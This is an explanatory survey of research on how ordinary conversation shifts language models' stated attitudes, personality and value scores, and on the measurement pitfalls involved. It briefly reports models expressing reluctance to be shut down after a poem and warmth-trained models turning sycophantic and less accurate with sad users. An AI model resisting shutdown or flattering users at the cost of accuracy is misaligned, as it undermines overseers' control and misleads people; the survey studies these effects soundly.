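# How ordinary conversation shifts a language model's persona, and what that means for evaluation

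## What is a persona shift, and what counts as an ordinary context?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots built on these models will usually answer questions about themselves, such as whether they like order, what they think of abortion or whether they mind being switched off. Their answers can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. In an example from 2023, a user announced a plan to unplug the model and asked whether it supported the idea, and it answered yes. When the same question came after the model had written a first-person poem at the user's request, it answered no, although nobody had argued the point or told it to play someone who fears death.

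One way to describe such a change is that the poem changed which character's answer the model was producing. A persona shift, in this sense, is a difference in the character that a model's answers express from one context to another. This matters for testing because evaluators usually question a model in a short prompt with no conversation before it, while users meet the same model halfway through a long exchange. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, argued that such minimal tests may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves once people use it.

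### How the context enters an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around it normally draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's answer to the unplugging question can therefore vary. It might give "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, and those numbers depend on all the preceding text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this as p(y | x, c), the probability of answer y to question x given the accumulated context c. It defines a belief shift as any difference between p(y | x, c) and p(y | x, ∅), where ∅ is an empty context.

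The context is all the text in the model's input when it answers. It includes earlier turns, documents, the output of tools such as a search engine, and the system prompt, which is a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that users often never see. A probe is a fixed question that researchers ask a model in several contexts. A context prefix is the text they place before the probe to see whether the answer changes.

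Developers build these models in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of books, articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model, which has no settled manner and continues whatever text it receives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and a plausible continuation has to account for what he wants. A base model can already pass for an assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript in which an assistant gives helpful replies. Researchers prompted one this way in 2021, using fourteen sample conversations.

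Post-training makes the arrangement more reliable. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The techniques include training on curated conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model according to people's ratings of its replies. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model that is good at predicting the replies of one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

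A persona is the character a model answers as, including its traits, views and manner. The default persona is the helpful assistant that appears when nobody asks for anything else. An assigned persona is a character that someone has explicitly told the model to play. For example, Kovač and colleagues began a test by telling a model that it was Gandalf. Using these terms doesn't require a view about what goes on inside the model. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long programming sessions, defines persona drift only by observable changes in how a model responds and does not assume that the model has a lasting identity.

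### How researchers test attitudes

The simplest probe is a yes/no question. The model reads a statement, such as one praising tidiness, and answers whether it would say something like that. Geng and colleagues used a similar format, a choice between supporting and opposing a position on topics such as gun control or single-use plastics. Graded scales detect smaller shifts. A Likert scale has a few steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and Geng and colleagues also asked for a number from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

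To measure personality, most researchers use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. These measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *FATE-5* (2026) lists the main instruments as the Big Five Inventory, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory and the IPIP-NEO-120, which also scores narrower facets of each trait. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) used a longer version of the IPIP-NEO with 300 items, 60 for each trait. Some of those items are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score. This helps to identify a respondent that agrees with everything.

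The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Kovač and colleagues measured them in language models with a dedicated questionnaire, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item briefly describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. The answers give a profile of values, and their order is often more informative than any single score.

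*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether such questionnaires work on a language model by applying the checks that psychologists apply to a new test. One is whether the items for a trait agree with each other. The other is whether a trait such as extraversion on the IPIP-NEO correlates with the same trait on the Big Five Inventory, and clearly more strongly than with the other four traits. A questionnaire can pass both checks in one context and still return a different profile in the next, because neither check involves a change of context. Psychologists can mostly assume that a random chat beforehand will not drastically change a person's values, but Kovač and colleagues found that this assumption fails for many of the models they tested. The question format also matters. *FATE-5* cites earlier work in which a model's measured personality changed substantially after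 a switch from agreement scales to forced choice, where the respondent must pick one of the statements offered.

All these instruments record a model's statements about its beliefs, preferences and character, which can differ from its behavior. Geng and colleagues therefore also gave models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, much as booking a table at a vegan restaurant implies something about veganism. Stated positions and choices tended to shift together, but often by different amounts.

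### Two opposite uses of "persona drift"

Persona drift is a persona shift that develops over the turns of one session. But researchers use the term for movements in opposite directions, and papers on one freely cite papers on the other.

Lu and colleagues use "drift" to mean that a model departs from its default assistant persona and slips into bizarre or harmful replies. Ding and colleagues study a milder departure from the default persona. When they asked a model about its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, it would typically say it had no preferences. After a long, real coding session, it named Python and praised the quick feedback.

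Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, use "drift" in the opposite sense, to mean a model's progressive divergence from an assigned role, in their case a student with ADHD. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models and followed each through more than 100 rounds of dialogue. The models' Big Five scores moved away from those of the characters and towards those of the same models with no character assigned. As the characters faded, the models also refused more unsafe requests, whereas Lu and colleagues connect departure from the default with more harmful answers.

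*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a case of this second kind in a deployed system, a personal agent called Paul that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after repeated automated status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as somebody else. This happened because the software sent the text describing Paul when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed, while keeping the conversation history. In reconstructions, 37 of 40 sessions without that text showed at least one of the failures the paper defines, compared with none of the 20 sessions that included it on every turn.

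Fraile Navarro then asked the agents that seemed to have recovered to identify themselves. By the scoring rule he had fixed in advance, none of the 18 identified itself as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents whose persona text had never gone missing. So a conversation can look normal even when a direct question reveals a shift. Leins and colleagues describe earlier work that found the opposite, with models answering direct questions in character but losing the character in spontaneous conversation. An evaluation that uses only a questionnaire or only a transcript could therefore miss a shift.

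Part of the confusion over the term goes back to a 2024 paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, which found that chatbots stopped following their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. An earlier version had "persona drift" in its title. The later version calls the effect "instruction drift", which fits better because many of the prompts had nothing to do with character (one was an instruction to always reply in French). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) nevertheless cites the result as evidence that models leave the personality their provider gave them. That is a stretch, because a model that stops following an instruction to reply in French has, if anything, gone back to its default. When reading any report of drift, it helps to check which persona the model started from.

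### Where ordinary contexts end

Kovač and colleagues separate wanted changes in the values a model expresses from unwanted ones. A change is wanted if a developer has told the model to be Gandalf, and unwanted if it comes from a chat about chess or grammar. They add that the boundary depends on the application. A simulation of many different people needs a model that changes with its role, while a company worried about misuse may prefer values that stay the same even in role.

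An ordinary context is text typical of normal use that neither tells the model who to be nor pushes it towards a particular answer. Examples include a request for a poem, a question about history, and a document to summarise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues drew some of their dialogues from real users' requests, including one for a shortbread recipe. Ding and colleagues collected 57 working sessions from volunteers. Most of the sessions involved software engineering, and each had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. Ordinary contexts exclude explicit role instructions, deliberate persuasion, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

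Geng and colleagues classified contexts by whether they involved deliberate persuasion. In their "intentional" tasks, another model argued with the model being tested, while in the "non-intentional" tasks the model only read or did research. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases after persuasion and in 13.5% after reading. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of intent, because the persuasion trials concerned moral dilemmas and safety queries and the reading trials concerned political survey questions. Even so, quoting the larger figure as a measure of how everyday use affects a model would be a mistake.

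Many contexts are borderline. Asking for a first-person poem partly assigns the model a persona, and Lu and colleagues found that requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from their default. The texts that Geng and colleagues gave models to read included political books of up to 80,000 words. Nobody was trying to persuade the model, but people who write such books generally hope to persuade their readers. Conversations are even harder to classify. Lu and colleagues traced their worst cases to deliberate jailbreaks, users who slowly escalated, and conversations whose content alone caused the problem. A user in distress may escalate without planning to.

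Intent is also a poor criterion on its own, because a model receives only text, and a novelist and an attacker could send the same paragraph. It is more workable to classify a context by how the experimenter chose it. Someone who tries a thousand poems and keeps the one that reverses the model's answer about unplugging has built an attack out of harmless material. If the same poem is drawn at random from what users request, it is an ordinary context, and the result is some evidence about ordinary use.

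### When a changed answer counts as a shift

Directional shift is the average movement of answers in one direction when a context is added. Context variability is how far answers differ from one context to another, whether or not the average moves. Suppose a model says yes to one question with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2, and after a poem those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The directional shift is zero because the average is still 0.5, but context variability captures the change of 0.6 in each answer. Someone reading an evaluation that reports only the average would conclude that this model is stable.

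Both measures have to be compared with how often answers change by chance. Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability p, and a researcher asks it twice in the same context. The answers differ if they are yes then no, or no then yes. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of a changed answer is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and still 18% at p = 0.9. This rate of change under plain repetition is the noise floor. If a researcher asks a model 100 questions with p = 0.9, once before a poem and once after it, about 18 answers should change even if the poem has no effect.

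This makes the unplugging example look like weaker evidence of a persona shift. If the model was equally likely to answer yes or no, it would answer yes and then no in a quarter of trials even without the poem.

Subtracting the noise floor from the count of changed answers is also not enough. If a context moves the probability of yes from p to q, the chance that the two answers differ is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When p = 0.5, this equals 50% whatever q is. A context could therefore turn an evenly split model into one that always says yes, and its answers would be expected to change no more often than if the question were repeated in the original context. To detect the shift, a researcher has to estimate both probabilities, either by asking many times in each context or by reading them directly from the model where the developer allows it.

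Graded scales have a version of the same problem. Geng and colleagues score movement on their 0–100 scale as positive when it goes against the model's initial stance. If a model randomly answers 40 half the time and 60 the other half, half of all pairs of repeated answers will differ. Each of those pairs counts as a move of 20 points against the initial stance, so the average shift is 10 points even without any context.

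Some experimenters, including Luz de Araujo and colleagues, remove the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. Repeating a question should then give the same answer each time. But a drop in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer, so a changed answer may reflect almost no change in the model.

A long text before a question might affect the answer regardless of its content, so length needs a separate baseline. As a control, Ding and colleagues used meaningless Latin-like filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real coding session. They put each probe to the model after each text and measured drift as the difference in scores.

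## Can a harmless request for a poem change the next answer?

The unplugging example comes from *Storytelling Makes GPT-3.5 Deontologist* (2023), a small study published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Ethan Perez and colleagues had recently published a large set of short questions for measuring the personality, politics and self-preservation of language models. Evaluators asked those questions under one basic prompt, as Perez acknowledged, and the 2023 study tested whether the answers would change after a little everyday conversation. OpenAI has since withdrawn the models tested, so the specific results are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it measures directional shift and context variability separately.

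### The 2023 experiment

The researchers wrote requests for a first-person poem, a brief first-person story, a short satirical piece and a short opinion piece. They gave each request four times to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, and kept all sixteen pieces. They expected the pieces to vary in emotion, character and opinion. These count as ordinary contexts because the researchers did not select those that changed answers most.

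The researchers used each request and the text it produced as a context prefix. The model being tested saw the request, then the finished poem or story as if the model had written it, and then the probe. The researchers also gave the model every probe without a prefix to get its default answer.

The probes covered nine behaviors. Two were personality traits (conscientiousness and neuroticism), and four were views: political conservatism, opposition to legal abortion, Buddhism, and deontology, the view that moral rules, not consequences, make an act right or wrong. The other three were reluctance to be shut down, a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later, and awareness of being an AI. Five models from OpenAI's davinci series, with increasing amounts of fine-tuning (further training after pre-training), answered the probes. The experiment used about 32,000 dialogues and cost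 less than $200.

For each probe, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave the two permitted answers. They called an answer positive if it matched the behavior. For conscientiousness, "yes" to a statement praising tidiness would be positive. They then divided the probability of the positive answer by the sum of both probabilities. If a model gives the positive answer a probability of 0.3, the negative answer 0.1 and all other continuations 0.6, the normalized probability is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

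Reading probabilities directly avoids the noise floor, but normalizing them hides how likely the model was to give either answer. A model that would almost always have said something else can still appear to strongly favor one of the two.

### Which answers moved

Many contexts hardly changed the average answer. The clearest exceptions were changes in agreement with deontological statements. Stories made text-davinci-001 less likely to agree, while all four kinds of writing made text-davinci-003 more likely to agree. Both models read the same sixteen texts, so the texts alone cannot have determined the direction of the shift. The researchers could not explain why the models shifted in opposite directions.

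The study's title overstates the role of stories. Poems, satire and opinion pieces shifted text-davinci-003 the same way, so any earlier exchange could have caused the shift, whatever its content. The study did not include a filler control, which would have helped settle this.

For deontology and Buddhism, the study also cannot rule out that the contexts only made the models more or less agreeable. For most of the attitudes and traits, the question set contained both statements that fit the behavior and statements that contradicted it. The researchers dropped the contradicting statements for deontology because many of them described plain selfishness, such as cheating people for one's own benefit, and for Buddhism because they often endorsed another religion. This left "yes" as the answer that fit the behavior in every question about these two, so a context that made a model more agreeable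 would have looked like a turn towards both. The answers of text-davinci-003 did move towards both. Those of text-davinci-001 moved away from both, as they would if the contexts had made it less agreeable.

The results for satire are harder to dismiss this way, because the conscientiousness and neuroticism questions included statements of both kinds. After satirical pieces, text-davinci-001 scored higher on neuroticism, lower on conscientiousness and lower on opposition to abortion. The researchers interpreted this as a coherent move away from orderliness and respect for authority, which would fit a change of persona. Poems also raised the model's neuroticism score, possibly because they described emotion so often. The researchers proposed both interpretations after seeing the results, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single trend.

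### The variability measure

The researchers measured context variability as how much the probability of a positive answer changes, on average, when one context replaces another. For one probe, this measure is the average of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over pairs of contexts i and j, where pᵢ is the normalized probability of the positive answer in context i.

Suppose a model gives a positive answer with probability 0.6 by default, and with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 after four different pieces of writing. The average of the four is also 0.6, so there is no directional shift. But the six possible pairs differ by 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, a mean gap of 0.33. The expected gap between probabilities drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 is one third, so the model's probabilities on this question are about as scattered as random ones. The mean gap would be even larger, about one half, if half of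 a large set of contexts produced a certain yes and the other half a certain no.

The variability measure compares contexts with each other and leaves out the default answer. If every poem and story moved a probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the variability would be zero and the directional shift 0.8. Reporting only the variability would hide that reversal, so evaluators need to report both figures.

On questions about whether the model knew it was an AI, the contexts produced no overall shift in several of the models but made their individual answers vary considerably.

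Variability in conscientiousness fell as fine-tuning increased. The researchers thought this was consistent with training that rewards conscientious answers in many contexts. Part of the fall could also be arithmetic, because the same change in odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A context that multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but one of 0.98 only to 0.993. Users would still see more stable answers, even if context changed the odds as much as before.

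The sample was also small. Seven of the nine behaviors had only 20 questions each, while deontology and conscientiousness had 100. Each kind of writing had four examples, so one odd poem could affect the result for poems as a whole. Text-davinci-003 generated all the prefixes, which kept the texts constant across models, but the other four models were continuing a conversation they probably would not have produced.

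### Wikipedia paragraphs and political opinions

Two years later, *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025, ACL student workshop) tested shorter and duller contexts on newer models. Each context was the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about one of six household objects, six kinds of music or the six most recent US presidents. The objects were meant to have no political associations, and the presidents were included for comparison because they obviously do.

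After each paragraph, the model responded to one of the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire scores people from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The models answered in free text, as they would for a user, and a second model converted each answer into one of the test's four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its labels matched a human annotator's in 91% of 200 sampled answers.

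D'Avenia and Basile also varied the wording, using ten ways of asking the question and four added instructions to take a clear position. That gave 40 test scores for each model and context. They then estimated the average shift that each paragraph caused, allowing for differences between wordings.

The study focused on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, modified to suppress an internal direction linked to refusal. The original model took no clear position in about 35% of its answers, compared with about 5% for the modified one. Where the original did take a position, the two versions gave the same answer only 68% of the time, so results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

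In the modified Llama, a paragraph about a table moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right, and paragraphs about a bottle, a cup and a plate moved it by about one point. A paragraph about a sink had no reliable effect on the economic score but moved the social score 0.97 points towards authoritarianism. One about gospel music moved the social score by 1.46 points. The paragraph on Donald Trump moved the economic score by 5.25 points and the social score by 3.01. The test's website placed Trump and Hillary Clinton about one point apart on the economic axis in 2016, so D'Avenia and Basile do not regard a one-point shift as trivial.

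These are averages over many wordings. Depending on the wording, the object paragraphs moved the economic score anywhere from about two points left to four points right. Someone who tried only one wording could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

All six object paragraphs moved the modified Llama's economic score to the right. Tables and cups have little in common politically, so much of the shift probably came from having any encyclopedia paragraph before the question. If so, the objects can serve as a rough filler control for the music. The table below subtracts the objects' average effect from the effects of reggae and hip-hop, a calculation that D'Avenia and Basile do not make. Figures are points on the economic axis, and negative numbers mean a shift to the left.

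| Model | Six objects, average | Reggae | Reggae minus objects | Hip-hop | Hip-hop minus objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, modified | +0.90 | −0.16 | −1.06 | −0.07 | −0.97 |
| Llama, original | +1.42 | +0.29 | −1.13 | +0.62 | −0.80 |
| Mistral, original | −0.19 | −1.27 | −1.08 | −1.15 | −0.96 |
| Mistral, modified | −0.01 | −1.35 | −1.34 | −0.99 | −0.98 |

In the unadjusted scores, reggae had almost no effect on the modified Llama but moved both versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company of the same name, more than a point to the left. Relative to the objects, it moved all four models left by a similar amount. So adding any context may have an effect that varies by model, and the content may have a separate, more consistent effect. The evidence for this is thin because the four models come from only two families, the original Llama's refusals make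 its scores unreliable, and nobody has tested the adjusted figures for significance.

The content effect is at least plausible. D'Avenia and Basile suspected that musical genres might carry political associations, so they added the objects. In one answer about globalization, the model compared its argument to reggae's origins in Jamaica's social and economic struggles. The objects sometimes turned up in the answers too. When asked about sex outside marriage after the paragraph on sinks, the model replied that "as a sink" it had no personal beliefs on moral matters.

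The experiment used small models, had only one paragraph for each object or genre, and put the context and the question in a single message. It did not test what happens when a user chats about music and asks about taxes in a later message.

### A sad user, a close friend, a career at stake

A paragraph about cups gives a model no reason to change its political views, but some other contexts do give it a reason to change its answer. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the details of moral dilemmas in ways known to affect human judgment, such as the consequences of an act or the relationships involved. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule. Those details were part of the dilemma, so the models may have answered differently simply because the question had changed, which makes the result weak evidence of a persona shift.

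A remark about the user's mood falls between these cases. It may be a good reason to answer more gently, but it has no bearing on whether the earth is flat. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher put such remarks before factual questions in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They measured accuracy rather than stated attitudes. The advantage is that the questions have correct answers, so a shift towards error is clearly unwanted.

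The researchers tested five models: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also trained a "warm" version of each on real conversations, after rewriting the model's replies to sound caring and close. All ten models answered up to 1,625 questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. In some conditions, the user first said something personal, for example that everything was going wrong lately, that they could let their guard down with the model, or that their career depended on the answer.

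Without such a remark, warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Because the gap can grow when the warm model gets worse or when the original improves, these figures don't show how much a sad remark affects a model without warmth training.

We can separate the two using the accuracy figures in the same study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a remark precedes the question. Each figure is a simple average over the five models.

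| What the user expresses | Original models | Warm models |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | −0.6 | −5.2 |
| Anger | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| Happiness | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Closeness to the model | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Admiration for the model | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| High stakes | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| Low stakes | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Sadness hardly affected the original models. The 0.6-point change is small enough to be chance, since the models sampled their answers with some randomness. The large effect of sadness therefore depends on the warmth training, and this study is not evidence that language models in general become less accurate when users are sad. Closeness had little effect on either group.

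The effect was uneven even among the five warm models, so the average drop of 5.2 points describes none of them well. After a sad remark, accuracy fell by about 12 points each for the smaller Llama and Qwen and by 6.6 points for the larger Llama. It rose by 0.7 points for GPT-4o and 4.6 points for Mistral-Small.

A control experiment suggests that the warm style mattered more than retraining itself. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the larger Llama and Qwen on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. After a sad remark, these models' scores fell by 2.5 and 0.4 points. When the researchers instead used the system prompt to tell the original models to be warm, a sad remark lowered each model's score by about 2 points.

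High stakes are the exception to this pattern. They lowered accuracy about as much in the original models as in the warm ones, and all five originals got worse, by 1.1 to 5.7 points. The originals were also 3.3 points less accurate with high stakes than with low stakes, where the user said, for instance, that they were just curious.

Some of the high-stakes remarks, however, hinted at the answer the user wanted when placed before a question about a conspiracy theory. In one, the user claimed to have publicly advocated "this position", and in another, to have already acted on the information. Open hints had a larger effect. The original models' accuracy fell by 4.9 points when users gave a wrong answer as their own belief or said they doubted the right one. Some of the apparent effect of high stakes may therefore be a milder form of agreement with the user.

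## How stable are personality and value scores across topics and question order?

A poem that changes one answer doesn't necessarily change a model's personality profile, because the profile averages dozens of answers into a few scores. Researchers also define stability differently. Some check whether a model ranks its values in the same order, some whether it preserves the differences between the characters it plays, and others whether it gives the same answer twice. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, which explains part of the disagreement between studies.

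### Two measures from the study of people

Psychologists who follow people over many years distinguish two kinds of stability. Kovač and colleagues measured both in language models, comparing scores across conversation topics instead of over time.

Ipsative stability is how well one respondent keeps its own order of values. Suppose that after a chat about chess a model ranks five values in this order: benevolence, self-direction, security, achievement, power. After a chat about grammar, the top two have changed places, and so have the bottom two. The ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have become 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of n items using d, the change in each item's rank:

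ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four values have each moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and reversed orders −1. With all ten of Schwartz's values, the same two swaps would give 0.98. If the top value dropped to sixth place while the others kept their order, the correlation would be 0.82.

Rank-order stability is how well respondents keep the same order when ranked by their scores on one value. For example, a model might play both Joan of Arc and Elvis Presley, with Joan scoring higher on tradition. Their order is stable if Joan still scores higher after a conversation about chess.

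Both measures ignore the size of a change. If a context makes a model rate every value one point higher, its ipsative stability is still a perfect 1. If three characters score 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 on benevolence in one context and 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0 in another, their rank-order correlation is −1, although no score has moved by more than 0.2. A model that plays every character nearly the same way can therefore have low rank-order stability even if the topic hardly changes its scores.

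### Changing the topic

In the 2024 experiments, each of 21 models talked to a copy of itself playing a human user. An opening message set the topic, which was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The two copies exchanged three messages, and then the tested model received one item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Kovač and colleagues asked each of the 40 items separately after the same conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Apart from chance, any difference between topics therefore came from the conversation.

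The models answered while playing 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, and with no assigned persona. The table shows two of the most stable models. The figures for humans come from one study of children aged 10 to 12 and another of adults aged 20 to 28.

| Respondent | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 0.43 (Tolkien), 0.50 (real people) | 0.84 |
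| Qwen-72B | 0.24 (Tolkien), 0.46 (real people) | 0.73 |
| People, 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People, 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Every model had lower rank-order stability than the people did. With no assigned persona, a few models matched or passed the human figures for ipsative stability, while others were far below them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 0.47, and its base model scored 0.17. Every fine-tuned model was more stable on this measure than its base version, as one would expect if post-training gives a model a default persona.

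Kovač and colleagues point out that the comparison favors the models, because the people had years to change, while for the models only the topic changed. A model that scores below people is therefore clearly less stable, but a higher score may not mean that a model is more stable.

Mixtral, another of Mistral's models, largely kept its own order of values but often changed the order of its characters. This may be because it gave many characters similar profiles, so small changes could reorder them. The researchers found that its characters became more alike as conversations grew longer.

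Two separate conversations about chess would also differ, and the correlations in the table don't measure how much instability such random differences would cause. Length may also matter. In a larger test with 14 contexts and two models, stability was lower in contexts with longer opening messages.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), gives better evidence that content matters. Switching the text before the questionnaire from questions about Python to questions about C++ caused a large change in ChatGPT's achievement score, as did switching from a Wikipedia paragraph on jazz to one on gospel for its stimulation score. The two texts in each pair have much the same form, so these changes are unlikely to come merely from having some text before the questionnaire.

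The models in these experiments are now old. The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, run by the same French research group, the Flowers Team, extends the rank-order test to 31 open-weight models, up to Llama 4 and Qwen3 from 2025. It includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Scores range from about zero, the same as a dummy baseline, to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because Flowers Team changed the test. In most settings, each character now gets a different topic, and some contexts contain Reddit posts and run to 6,000 tokens. The new test appears harder. Mixtral scores only 0.28 on it, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that scored 0.28 on the Tolkien characters now scores 0.03. The best newer models' score of 0.81 therefore probably reflects real progress. That progress has been uneven, since Llama 4 Scout scores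 only 0.50.

The leaderboard also checks whether a model's answers have the structure Schwartz's theory predicts, with answers to questions about the same value correlating. On one common index of fit, psychologists consider anything above 0.90 acceptable, and the best model reaches 0.845. So even a model that keeps its characters in a stable order may not be using the questionnaire's ten values the way people do.

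### Changing the questionnaire

By the time a model reaches the thirtieth statement in a questionnaire, its context may include the 29 earlier statements and its own answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects the model's answers in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They gave models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated one statement at a time from 1 to 5, and the researchers repeated this with 250 random question orders. Across all their experiments, they collected more than two million responses from 25 open models, and added two Claude models for one test.

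No chat about poems or chess came before the questions, so conversation content cannot explain the results. Most of the tests also ran without random sampling.

Question order still changed the answers. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from their average, above 0.3 for individual questions. For example, a model that answers 4 in 90% of orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that rare answers, two or three standard deviations from the average, could appear as sudden shifts in behavior. This warning applies better to smaller models, whose answers varied more, because three standard deviations of 0.3 add up to 0.9 points, less than one step on the scale.

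Trait scores may be steadier than single answers because each one averages several questions, about nine in the Big Five Inventory. If question order affected each answer independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer would shrink to 0.1 for the trait score. It would shrink less if a particular order pushed answers for the same trait in the same direction.

Larger models were more consistent, but their scores were also more extreme, with higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. Tosato and colleagues note that the extreme scores may explain part of the greater consistency, because an answer near the end of a scale has less room to vary. They also rewrote statements that make little sense for a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the adapted questionnaires varied about as much as answers to the originals, so the instability is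 not just a result of asking a language model about human feelings.

The researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added no reliable variability beyond that from reordering, but it did add some in the four larger models.

Tosato and colleagues found that among Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models, those that wrote out their reasoning first gave less consistent answers than those that answered immediately. In OpenAI's open models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning. They suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads it to a different answer. But they ran this test with random sampling, so a one-digit reply depended on one random draw, while a page of reasoning depended on hundreds. Some of the added variability may therefore come from random sampling rather than greater sensitivity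 to question order.

### Repeating a question, and rewording it

Separating these two effects requires repeating the same prompt. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) put each question ten times to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has six answer options, and 1,613 dilemmas in which the model chose between two actions. They also had the models answer in free text.

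| Model | Questionnaire: answer changed at least once | Dilemmas: action changed at least once | Questionnaire in free text: same stance all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

The questionnaire figures make the models look less stable than they are, because a question counts as changed if even one of its ten answers differs. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, the chance that all ten answers agree is about p¹⁰. A model that gave its usual answer 86% of the time on every question would show a change on about 77.5% of questions, the same as Llama.

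The format affected consistency at least as much as the choice of model did. GLM4-9B changed its answer to every questionnaire item at least once but never changed its action in a dilemma. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of answer options explains much of this gap. Mistral-7B was perfectly consistent on the multiple-choice questionnaire but the least consistent of the four models in free text, while GLM4-9B showed the opposite pattern. Some free-text replies repeated the prompt without taking a position, which may account for part of the inconsistency.

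Mistral-7B also shows why repeating a prompt is not enough to establish that a model's answers are stable. It never changed its answer to an identical prompt, so its noise floor was zero. But after small changes to the prompt, its answers matched the original ones only 20.5% of the time, close to the roughly 17% expected from random choices among six options.

The order of answer options can also affect value scores. When Du and colleagues swapped the content of the two options in the dilemmas, Llama-3-8B chose the same value as before in only 33% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The model tended to pick the second option whatever it contained, so its apparent values partly reflected the order of the options. Changing only the labels, from numbers to letters or the reverse, left about 87% of its choices the same.

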